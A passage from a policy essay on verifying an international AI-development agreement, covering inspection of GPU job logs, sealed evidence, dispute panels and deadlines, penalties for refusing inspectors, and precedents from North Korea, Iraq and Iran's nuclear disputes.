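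The claim that the secrets are already out is partly right. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that publishing general technical measurements would not shift the balance, because most or all frontier companies in the US and China already understand them well. But a company can know the usual training methods without having another company's model weights. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms on 8 September 2026 of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, it suggests that these firms did not have the American weights, since a company with the weights would have much less reason to copy a model answer by answer.

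Theft is also slow, risky and incomplete, whereas inspectors would have legal access every day. In Gan's example, which rests on assumptions rather than measurements, the country that is behind gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If inspections sped up that spread, the leader would have less time to respond to cheating, and the inspections would undermine the agreement they were meant to support. The theft argument is weakest for military secrets, which aren't shared on company message boards. A promise not to misuse what inspectors learn would offer little reassurance. Kimmel recalls that the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage was short-lived and unenforceable.

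Daley's warning holds for raw data. The power detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested would collect at least 173,000 readings a day, and anyone who kept them could probably see when training runs started, crashed and resumed. The warning applies much less to narrow answers. A yes-or-no machine reveals only one bit however accurate it is, and the missile sensor at Votkinsk gave both inspectors better evidence and the Soviet Union better protection. Daley allows for this by asking for "filterability", a design in which the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but whether filterability would work against a hostile state remains conjecture.

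The vicious circle therefore comes more from collecting and keeping data than from monitoring itself. To avoid it, the detector could run on site and release only its verdict, but somebody would still have to keep the raw readings, because a host that disputes an alarm will want experts to examine them. The inspectorate is a poor choice, because it could never prove that it had deleted its copy. It would be better to keep the readings at the site under both sides' seals and open them only if either side challenges a verdict.

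### A log that includes military jobs

Suppose an inspector asks for last month's job log at a commercial site with 10,000 H100s, where the defence ministry rents 2,000 of the chips. The operator is willing to show its commercial jobs, but the ministry refuses to show any of its own.

Leaving out the military lines would be a large concession. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 2,000 chips can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, twice the level at which MIRI's drafts ban training, and would reach the limit for post-training in about 35 hours. Inspectors could rule out a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP that month only if the missing lines covered fewer than about 960 chips.

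Showing everything would be just as bad for the ministry, but inspectors don't need most of what the log contains.

| Entry in the log | What it tells inspectors | What it gives away | What the host could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop times | How many chip-hours to account for | When military work surges | A monthly total |
| Chips used and their links | Whether a job could be training | How much computing the military has | The total number of chips |
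| Files read and written | Whether a job produced new weights | Names of models and data | A yes-or-no answer |
| User and project | Usually nothing about compliance | Which unit does what | Nothing |

The inspectors would first check that the log is genuine. If the system hashes each line separately and then combines the hashes, the host can reveal the commercial lines and only the hashes of the military ones. Inspectors can then count the withheld lines and confirm that nobody has rewritten them. Log entries are short and predictable, so the system should add a random number to each line before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could guess an entry, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

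They would then add up the hours. The military share of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours is 1.44 million. If the commercial lines and the military total together don't match the site's power records, some hours have been left out.

The military lines would go into a small computer with no network connection, made from parts that both sides have examined. It would run a single agreed check for any job, or chain of jobs that passed files to one another, that used more than a set number of chip-hours and wrote a new set of weights. The check would cover chains because an operator could split a forbidden run into short jobs with harmless names. Serving users mostly involves reading weights, while training writes new ones, so the computer could usually tell them apart. An operator might disguise the new weights as another kind of file, so inspectors would also want the result from a power detector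 on that part of the building. Afterwards the ministry would keep the computer, and the inspectors would take away an identical one to check for tampering.

If both answers are no, the inspectors leave knowing how many chips the ministry rents and how busy they were over a month, which is still useful to a rival. If either answer is yes, they need to see more, and they could use the chemical treaty's exceptional rule, under which one named inspector reads only the lines for the suspicious job. Choosing someone from a third country would make this easier to accept, though the CIA's reported use of the inspections in Iraq gives the ministry reason to doubt any outsider.

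The dispute would be far simpler if the ministry had never rented chips in a commercial building. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment before any agreement exists. That would protect the commercial site, but the ministry's 2,000 chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks anywhere else, and their location might become a secret too. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in containers that inspectors examine once and then monitor remotely, without knowing where they are. They list this as a research topic, so no ministry could offer it to inspectors yet.

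## How access disputes are decided

The defence ministry in the job-log example might refuse even the narrow check. It could argue that its chips fall outside the agreement, that the accusation is baseless, or that it only has to report a monthly total. An agreement needs a way to settle each argument, and one body may not be suited to settling all three.

### Coverage, grounds and sufficiency

A dispute over coverage is about whether the agreement applies to the site. MIRI's drafts require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. According to Scher and colleagues, chips count as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. Suppose a company keeps 12 H100s in each of two buildings and says the cable between them carries only 10 gigabits per second. Engineers can measure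 the cable in an afternoon, but finding out whether the buildings share jobs would take longer.

Other coverage disputes cannot be settled by measurement. The drafts also restrict research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, and such research could be done at a site with very few chips. Engineers can estimate how much computation a new training method saves, but governments have to decide how large a saving counts as a material advance.

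A dispute over grounds is about whether the evidence justifies an inspection. The drafts require "credible information" but don't define it. If the evidence is an alarm from a power meter, a technical panel can check the meter's calibration, repeat the calculation and estimate the chance that the alarm is real. If the evidence is an intercepted phone call, the panel would have to hear it, and the requesting state might choose to lose the dispute rather than reveal how it intercepted the call. Engineers also can't judge whether a government is requesting an inspection to slow down a competitor.

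A technical panel is most useful in disputes over sufficiency, meaning whether the access offered is enough, because the questions are mostly factual. If the host offers network records instead of a job log, for example, the panel would examine whether those records would have shown a forbidden run and whether the host could have altered them. The panel can't say how much risk to a military secret a government should accept. Negotiators can avoid that question by listing the acceptable substitutes in advance.

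### Commissions made up of the parties

Some agreements send disputes to a commission of the states that signed them. The best-known example comes from the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA's Additional Protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute over a suspected site, so the negotiators wrote a separate procedure. The UN Security Council (2016) published it with the resolution that endorsed the deal:

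1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about an undeclared site and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the IAEA requests access in writing. Iran may propose other ways of showing that nothing forbidden is there.
3. The two sides have 14 days from that request to reach an arrangement.
4. If they fail, Iran consults the deal's Joint Commission, which has up to seven days. If there is still no agreement, the commission advises on what Iran must do.
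5. Iran has three more days to do it.

The total is 24 days. The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. *Annex IV*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required consensus for most decisions but only five votes for a dispute over access. The commission had to meet within three days of a request, and it had no quorum requirement, so no member could stop a meeting by staying away. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without the support of a Western member.

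That was an unusually strong rule for a dispute involving great powers, but it had several gaps. The request for an explanation had no deadline, so Iran could have had much more than 24 days' warning. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted that the commission could only "advise". Under the text, however, Iran was expected to carry out the advice. Only the IAEA could start the procedure. INSS, an Israeli research institute, observed that a government with its own evidence would first have to persuade the agency. This protected Iran against invented accusations, but it also meant that a cautious agency could delay a well-founded one.

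The effect of the voting rule also depended on who stayed in the deal. After the United States left in May 2018, an access decision still needed five votes, but only seven members remained, so Iran, Russia and China could together block it. A simple majority rule, four of seven, would have let the three European countries and the EU decide.

For nuclear material, 24 days was defensible because uranium leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. In the same time, 10,000 H100s could complete eight training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

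New START had a smaller forum, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials met in private to settle questions about carrying out the treaty. The commission could make decisions only when both sides agreed. After Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022, the two governments scheduled a commission session in Cairo for 29 November to discuss resuming inspections.

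Russia postponed the session the day before it was due to begin, complaining that Washington wanted to talk only about inspections and ignored Russian priorities. A Russian deputy foreign minister acknowledged that the war in Ukraine had influenced the decision. The two sides never agreed on a new date. In January 2023 the U.S. State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty three weeks later.

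The dispute over access had a proper forum, but the state that had closed its sites had to attend. Adopting the Iran deal's quorum rule would not have helped, because if a two-member commission can decide with only one member present, that member can rule on its own complaint. A bilateral agreement therefore needs at least one decision-maker from outside the two parties.

### What the IAEA's board could do in 2020

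The IAEA's board has 35 member states, so it includes many outsiders to any given dispute. In January 2020, the agency asked to visit two places in Iran where it suspected past nuclear work, under the Additional Protocol, which allows visits on 24 hours' notice.

Iran refused, replying that it "will not recognize any allegation on past activities" and had no obligation to respond to one (IAEA, 2020). It cited the 2015 deal and a December 2015 board resolution that had closed an earlier investigation. This was a dispute over coverage, since Iran argued that the agency's rights didn't extend to old questions. On 31 January the agency answered that Iran had neither satisfied the requests nor offered another way to resolve them.

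Talks between senior officials in Tehran in April and May changed nothing, according to PassBlue's *The IAEA Voices ‘Serious Concern’ Over Blocked Access to Certain Iranian Sites* (2020). By June Iran was asking the IAEA to address "legal ambiguities" before any visit. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG Report on Inspection Dispute with Iran* (2020) assumed that these ambiguities concerned how to interpret the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying provisionally.

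In mid-June Rafael Grossi told the IAEA board that Iran had denied access for over four months and had avoided substantive discussion for almost a year. Britain, France and Germany introduced a resolution, and the board passed it within days by 25 votes to 2, with seven abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran*. The resolution (IAEA, 2020) reaffirmed that Iran had to cooperate fully and give access. Iranian lawmakers responded by calling for an end to voluntary monitoring under the Additional Protocol.

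Iran agreed to the visits only in late August, after Grossi travelled to Tehran. Inspectors took samples at the two sites about seven and eight months after the request, and the samples contained particles of processed uranium.

The vote itself was quick, but it came after more than four months of correspondence and talks, and Iran took another two months to consent. The IAEA still found its evidence because uranium particles had survived since around 2003, even though one of the three places it was asking about appeared to have been partly sanitised in 2019, as PassBlue reported. Job logs and model weights at an AI training site would not have survived a seven-month delay.

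Other governing councils would not necessarily have been faster. If a state asks the council of the Chemical Weapons Convention to obtain an explanation, the council has 24 hours to pass the request to the accused state, which has ten days to answer. The council then has another 24 hours to forward the reply, so one round can take 12 days. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for another, a group of experts can study the matter, and the council can hold a special session and recommend measures. The Test-Ban Treaty gives its council no power to impose a settlement in a general dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*. Such councils have stronger powers over inspections than over disputes about what the treaty means.

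### Arbitrators, judges and the Security Council

In arbitration, the parties appoint the people who decide the case. A tribunal usually has three members, one appointed by each side and a neutral president. A party can stall by not appointing anyone, so treaties often let an outsider make the appointment. Under Article 16 of one bilateral aviation agreement, the two sides' arbitrators have 60 days to agree on a president. If they fail, either side can ask the head of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council to appoint one within 30 days. Neither side can block such a tribunal forever, but it may take three months to complete after the first two arbitrators are appointed.

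The Iran deal included a faster procedure for general disputes. Either side could ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, which was due within 15 days. The wider dispute process also had short deadlines, but the participants could extend them. According to Iran Watch, Britain, France and Germany started that process on 14 January 2020, and the participants extended the discussions on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February.

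The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so an AI agreement would need a clause giving the court authority over disputes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its organs ask the court for an advisory opinion, but only with authorisation from the UN General Assembly.

The International Court of Justice usually takes years to reach a judgment, but it can issue interim orders much sooner. In March 1999, about a day after Germany's request, it ordered the United States to delay the execution of a German citizen, but Arizona executed him that evening. In 2022, 18 days after Ukraine's request, it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, and Russia ignored the order. The court can therefore rule quickly enough for an inspection dispute, but it cannot force a great power to comply.

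The Security Council has more power and can also act fast, as it did when it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. But the states most likely to dispute access to a training site, the United States and China, can each veto a binding decision. The UN Charter requires members to abstain from some votes on their own disputes, but the permanent members have rarely done so.

| Forum | What a decision needs | Speed | Who can stall it |
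|---|---|---|---|
| New START's commission | Agreement of both states | None unless both attend | Either state |
| Iran deal's Joint Commission | Five votes | Seven days, after 14 days of talks | Four members, or three after 2018 |
| IAEA board | Majority of votes cast | Days, once a case reaches it | The inspected state, by prolonging the talks beforehand |
| MIRI's November council | Both votes | No deadline | The United States or China |
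| Arbitration by an ad hoc tribunal | Two of three arbitrators | Months | A party that delays appointments, for a limited time |
| International Court of Justice | Majority of the judges | Days or weeks for an interim order, years for a judgment | A state that has not accepted its authority |
| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Hours, if the members agree | Any permanent member |

None of these forums is quick and also hard for a great power to stall. Arbitration is the closest to fixable, because most of its delay comes from setting up the tribunal after the dispute has begun.

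### MIRI's dispute article

Both of MIRI's drafts deal with disputes in Article XI. A state with a concern notifies the state it suspects, the director-general and the council at the same time. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. "If the issue is not resolved", the concerned state may ask the council for help, which "may include" requesting a challenge inspection. The council can have the technical staff collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. In the November draft, the council then decides by consensus between the United States and China.

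If these steps have to come before an inspection, the timetable is

time to entry = 5 days for clarification + the council's decision + 24 hours for access

The total is more than six days, because the council needs time to decide and the article gives it no deadline. It is unclear whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement. If they run from the acknowledgement, the total is at least seven and a half days. The September draft could add another day if the council has to seek consensus for 24 hours before voting. In six days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the level at which the drafts ban training.

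The acknowledgement is the least useful step, since it contains no information and a computer could send it in a second.

Whether an inspection has to wait depends on how Article XI fits with Article X, which covers challenge inspections. Article X doesn't require parties to ask for clarification before they request an inspection, and the council can propose an inspection without any request. The better reading is probably that the articles offer separate routes, so a state in a hurry can go straight to Article X.

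A host state that wanted time would argue the opposite, perhaps pointing out that Article XI mentions challenge inspections only after clarification has failed. China, Iran and Russia have argued much the same under the chemical convention, even though it expressly preserves the right to an inspection. MIRI's drafts don't expressly preserve that right, so the argument would be stronger there. Under the November draft, the council would have to settle the dispute, and the suspected power could veto the decision. Adding a sentence to Article XI providing that nothing in the article delays a request under Article X would remove the problem.

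The short deadlines in these drafts are also meant to discourage attacks. Article XII allows states to take "Protective Actions" against a dangerous AI project as a last resort, including sabotage through hacking and military strikes on chips. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines in hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting, though they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A slow procedure could make an attack more likely, because a government that believes a rival's training run will finish in three days has little reason to wait six days for an explanation.

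If a technical panel were created inside the agreement's technical body, the United States or China could cancel a ruling against itself, because the November draft lets each council member veto that body's decisions. The panel would need its own article that explicitly exempts its rulings from the veto.

### Entering before the ruling

The simplest way to protect against delay is to let inspectors in while the dispute continues. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for challenge inspections. Unless a large majority of its council stops the inspection within the first 12 hours, disputes over whether the convention covers the request and whether the request was justified wait until the inspectors have reported.

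Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA investigates suspected sites much more often under the Additional Protocol than under its older agreements, and attributes this to the lower political bar for doing so.

The objection to letting inspectors in before a panel rules is that the host cannot take back secrets they have seen. If the panel rules a week later that the request was abusive, the inspectors will still remember what they saw, and a copied file may have reached an intelligence agency. If the inspection is delayed instead, it can at least take place later.

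But delay at a training site can also do permanent damage, because the operator may erase the evidence or finish the model. A rough way to compare the two is that entry before a ruling is better when

*p* × *V* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that the suspicion is correct, *V* is the harm if delay lets a violation succeed, and *S* is the harm from the secrets that entry exposes. If a power detector's alarms are correct 8% of the time, as in the earlier example, early entry on an alarm is worthwhile only if a successful violation would be at least 12.5 times as harmful as the exposure. The two sides of a dispute will put very different numbers into the formula. Someone who fears that a forbidden model could kill everyone will easily conclude that the condition is met, while a government that mainly fears losing a commercial lead may not.

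Sealing what the inspectors collect narrows the disagreement by reducing *S*, the harm from exposure. If sealing prevented nine-tenths of that harm, the same 8% alarm would justify entry when a violation was only 1.25 times as harmful as unsealed exposure.

European competition inspectors already take disputed documents away under seal. When they searched the chemical company Akzo Nobel's offices near Manchester in February 2003, the company argued that some papers were confidential advice from its lawyers. The inspectors put copies of a disputed memo in a sealed envelope and took it with them, which preserved the evidence without settling the dispute on site. But the court did not rule on the company's claim until September 2007, more than four years later.

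To seal evidence at a training site, inspectors could enter and check that the site freeze is holding, without looking at any screens. A device that both sides have examined would copy the disputed logs and files, encrypt them and check them against the hashes recorded when the freeze began. The copy would stay in a safe on the site under both sides' seals. The November draft already bars the inspectors who approve training runs from removing data or storage devices, and the same rule would suit disputed evidence.

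The key could have three parts, held by the host state, the inspectorate and the panel, with any two enough to open the copy. If the panel rules for the inspectors, it and the inspectorate open the files. If it rules for the host, it and the host can open the safe and delete the files while the inspectors watch. The host and the inspectorate can also settle the matter without waiting for a ruling.

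Sealing protects files much better than it protects information about the building. Inspectors will still learn how many chips the site has and how its halls are laid out, and a former engineer among them may learn a good deal from the cabling. At a secret military site, those facts may be what the host most wants to hide. Sealing also can't stop the host from destroying the safe, although the host would have to do so openly.

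The freeze would have to continue until the ruling. By the earlier estimate, this would cost a site with 10,000 chips $240,000 a day if only training stops. That cost gives the host a reason to want a fast decision and a hostile requesting state a reason to delay it, so both sides need firm deadlines.

### A panel that rules within a day

Some arbitrators already decide disputes within a day. Since 1996 the Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent a temporary group of arbitrators to each Olympic Games, and its rules call for a decision within 24 hours of an application, because an athlete's race may be the next day. The group can work this quickly because its members are already in the city when a dispute begins, the rules are settled, and every athlete accepts the court's authority before competing.

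An AI agreement could prepare a panel in the same way. The two powers would approve a standing list of perhaps 30 engineers and lawyers, most from other countries, with some always on duty. For each case, a computer would draw three people from the list, at least two from outside the two countries, and they would decide by majority. Because the list would already exist, the panel could work while the inspection team travels. With MIRI's 24-hour deadline for access, the timetable might look like this.

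| Hours after the notice | Step | If someone fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The freeze begins and the panel is drawn | The computer draws a replacement for anyone who doesn't answer within an hour |
| 6 | The host files all its objections together | Later objections can't delay entry |
| 10 | The requesting state or the inspectorate replies | The panel uses the evidence it has |
| 12 to 16 | The panel hears both sides over a secure link | The hearing goes ahead without the missing side |
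| 22 | The panel rules on entry and on any substitute for it | Entry goes ahead, with all disputed material under seal |
| 24 | The inspectors enter | |
| 48 | The panel rules on the sealed material | One named inspector from a third country may read it |

The deadline for objections prevents a host from raising coverage, grounds and sufficiency one at a time over several days. Some disputes will arise only once inspectors are inside the building, when an operator covers a screen or withholds a log. One of the panel's engineers could travel with the team and rule on these within an hour or two. The ruling could be appealed to the other two panel members, and the material would stay sealed during the appeal.

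The most important choice is the default, which applies if the panel doesn't decide in time. The host would gain from delay if the default kept inspectors out, and the requesting state would gain if it gave them full access. The default in the table lets inspectors in but limits who reads the disputed files, so neither side gets everything it wants by causing a delay. It still favours inspection, which a host that expects frequent false accusations would object to.

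The panel should rule only on questions its members can judge. It could rule fully on sufficiency, and on coverage where the answer depends on measurements. On grounds, it should check only whether any evidence supports the request, and leave claims of bad faith to the council after the inspection. A state unwilling to share secret intelligence could use one of the on-demand visits described earlier, which need no grounds. Disputes about which research the agreement ought to restrict would also go to the council, because the panel's engineers have no authority to decide what governments meant or should have meant.

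A government that dislikes the panel's decisions could still try to disable it by blocking appointments. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear a case. An AI agreement could prevent this by keeping each panel member in office until a successor takes over. But if the two governments could not agree on a replacement, they might be stuck for years with a member they both distrusted.

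## What should follow when access is refused

Even if a panel rules within a day that inspectors may enter a training site, the host state can still keep them out. Forcing entry to a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would risk a war, so an agreement has to ensure that a state that has broken the rules fares worse by refusing than by letting inspectors in and being caught. Otherwise such states will refuse, and inspectors will see only the sites of states that have complied.

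### Counting a refusal as evidence

Refusing entry usually breaks an agreement by itself, but a government may prefer a reprimand for that to a finding that it trained a forbidden model. Under a rule of adverse inference, refusing or delaying access counts as evidence of the violation that the inspectors came to investigate. Courts apply the same idea when someone shreds a document, since the judge may assume that it would have hurt that person's case.

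A mild rule lets a council weigh a refusal of access alongside other evidence, and a stricter one presumes the host guilty until it shows otherwise. The most severe rule treats a refusal, or the loss of records the host had to keep, the same as a proven violation.

MIRI's November draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives the host 24 hours to admit inspectors but has no rule for a host that misses the deadline. The council could find a violation and then order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, so if the United States or China refused access, that state could veto the finding.

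### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how much the rule matters:

cheating pays if gain > chance of being found out × penalty

If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%. Suppose the authorities order an inspection half the time, inspectors arrive before the evidence is lost in 40% of those cases, and they then find the violation 90% of the time. The chance of being caught is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the expected penalty is 0.72 times the gain and cheating is worthwhile.

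Now suppose that losing or withholding evidence counts as a violation, and that inspectors who arrive late or never get in can prove it 90% of the time. It no longer matters whether they were fast enough, and the chance of a penalty rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The expected penalty is then 1.8 times the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile.

| Change to the first example | Chance of being found out | Expected penalty ÷ gain |
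|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Inspectors arrive in time 70% of the time | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Every violation leads to an inspection | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Lost or withheld evidence counts as a violation | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| The same rule, but only half of all findings lead to the penalty | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| The same rule, but the suspect can veto inspections | 0 | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the problem in the last two rows would remain with any figures. Adverse inference can make up for slow inspectors, but it can't help if nobody orders the inspection or imposes the penalty.

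The model also leaves out how states affect each other. Baker points out that weak verification makes cheating safer and also gives a state a reason to cheat before its rival does. A government that expects a forbidden AI model to give it lasting dominance may value that gain so highly that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

Equal penalties for refusing inspection and for cheating are enough to discourage cheating in advance, but they won't persuade a state that has already cheated to let inspectors in. Suppose each penalty is 4 times the gain from cheating, and inspectors who arrive in time have a 0.9 chance of finding the violation. If they find it, the host also loses the forbidden model, which is worth as much as the gain. Letting inspectors in then carries an expected loss of 0.9 × (4 + 1) = 4.5 times the gain. If the host refuses, it loses only 4 times the gain and keeps the model.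 The penalty for refusing therefore has to be higher than the penalty for a proven violation, or the agreement has to stop the host from using the model while access is refused.

### The cost to an innocent state

If every refusal is punished, innocent states that refuse access to protect their secrets are punished too. How often this happens depends on how much an inspection would reveal. Suppose that 100 states face inspections and 10 are guilty. Nine of the guilty states refuse, and 27 of the 90 innocent ones refuse because their sites also hold military files. Three-quarters of the refusing states are innocent, so a council that punished them all would usually be wrong.

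If the agreement offered those states a safe substitute, such as a yes-or-no check or a sealed copy, perhaps only two innocent states would still refuse, and nine of the eleven refusers would be guilty. Adverse inference should therefore apply only when a host has refused both entry and every substitute the panel accepts. Even then, two innocent states would face a penalty larger than the one for cheating.

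Lost records need similar care, because storage can fail and an honest operator may not know why a month of logs is missing. The rule is fairer if copies are kept off site, where an accident at the site would leave them intact.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and by July inspectors had found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The IAEA suspected that two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre held waste that would explain the mismatch. According to its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), officials briefly visited one of the sites in September and saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had an underground level.

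On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, arguing that they were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The board called access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that required it to accept inspections.

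The board's response on 1 April is the nearest precedent for adverse inference. The board found North Korea in breach. It also used an article of the safeguards agreement that allows a report to the UN Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted, so it did not have to prove that North Korea had diverted any. But the board itself could impose only mild penalties, such as suspending the agency's assistance, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to comply.

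In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor, which left inspectors unable to work out the reactor's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The agency's board counted this destruction of evidence as a further breach and suspended non-medical technical aid. North Korea left the agency three days later. In October the United States agreed to arrange new power reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its existing ones.

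That freeze probably achieved more than the reprimands had, since inspectors monitored it for eight years. But North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, more than 13 years after the refusal.

### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

Iraq was under a trade embargo throughout its disputes with UNSCOM, the commission that the Security Council set up to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. A United Nations chronology lists repeated refusals, including the stand-offs in Baghdad described earlier. In January 1993 Iraq barred the inspectors' aircraft. The Council called this a "material breach" and warned of serious consequences. On 19 January American, British and French aircraft bombed sites in southern Iraq. Iraq then told the inspectors that their flights could resume.

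Iraq faced much milder consequences for later refusals. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded unrestricted access to every site, and Iraq turned a team away the next day. In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside a "sensitive" site filmed people burning documents and dumping the ash in a river. The Council's president deplored recent incidents. In November, after Iraq demanded that the American inspectors leave, the Council restricted travel by officials who had obstructed inspections. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes the divided Council as "progressively more timid" after 1993.

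Iraq stopped all UNSCOM inspections on 31 October 1998, according to KTVZ's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. American and British forces bombed the country in December, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

The embargo on Iraq already applied, so the Security Council had little left to threaten except force. When Iraq refused access, the Council suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions, including in September 1998 (United Nations, *UNSCOM*), but this only made an existing penalty less likely to end. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes an Iraqi leadership that expected the sanctions to continue whether it disclosed more or kept denying.

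Inferences from bad behaviour can be very wrong. The United States took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had banned weapons, and that mistake contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq had secretly destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, an outline of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer. Its officials still acted as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation in 1995. Destroying the weapons without witnesses was itself a breach, and it left Iraq without proof that they were gone. An operator who deleted a forbidden model in private would be in the same position.

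### Sanctions that return by default

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a veto in the Security Council could not block the return of sanctions. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief in place, and if that resolution failed, including by veto, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News (2025)).

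Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to Rudaw. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Security Council to continue sanctions relief. Russia argued that the Europeans had no legal, political or procedural grounds for starting the process, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay by nine votes to four (United Nations' *UN / Iran Sanctions Vote*), and six earlier resolutions came back into force.

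The mechanism worked as intended, but it did not get inspectors into the sites that mattered most. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran moved to suspend its latest inspection arrangement with the IAEA. Thirty days is also long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete ten training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

### Inspecting Iran after the air strikes

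By then, the war was the larger obstacle to inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there on 13 June. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), they have never visited the plant and still don't know exactly where it is.

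Iran passed a law in late June suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

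The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Council. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

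In November the agency reported that since the summer it had been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant, and that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News).

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which no inspection could have done. But the agency lost track of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believes more than 200 kilograms are still at one site.

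Bombing also makes a refusal harder to interpret, because a government that fears another attack has a reason to conceal what it has left, whether or not it wants a nuclear weapon. Adverse inference should not apply automatically to a site that another member has attacked, and the attacker should not be able to invoke it. The same would hold for a bombed data centre, whose owner might hide its remaining chips while a copy of the model survived elsewhere.

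### What a refusal could trigger at a training site

An AI agreement has options that nuclear inspections lack, because an operator can switch chips off and on again without damaging them. The November draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and this rule could apply when a host refuses access, without any finding of guilt. Inspectors or approved devices would then confirm that the chips stay off. The host would also be unable to use those chips to finish a forbidden run.

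If a host refuses access, inspectors can't confirm the shutdown in person. A power meter that the inspectorate controls could confirm it instead, since 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. Where no such meter exists, the agreement should treat the shutdown as unproven. The draft also mentions mechanisms that would let the council disable chips remotely, but these would need security features that a state couldn't break.

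Switching off one site prevents further training there but is a weak punishment. If a forbidden model is worth $1 billion, the penalty in the earlier example is $4 billion. A site with 10,000 chips would lose $600,000 a day, so it would have to stay off for 18 years to lose that much. Switching off all of a country's declared chips would cost $600 million a day if it had 10 million of them, and would reach $4 billion within a week. But it would also cut off every hospital and business that depends on those chips, and it would hurt an innocent state as much as a guilty one.

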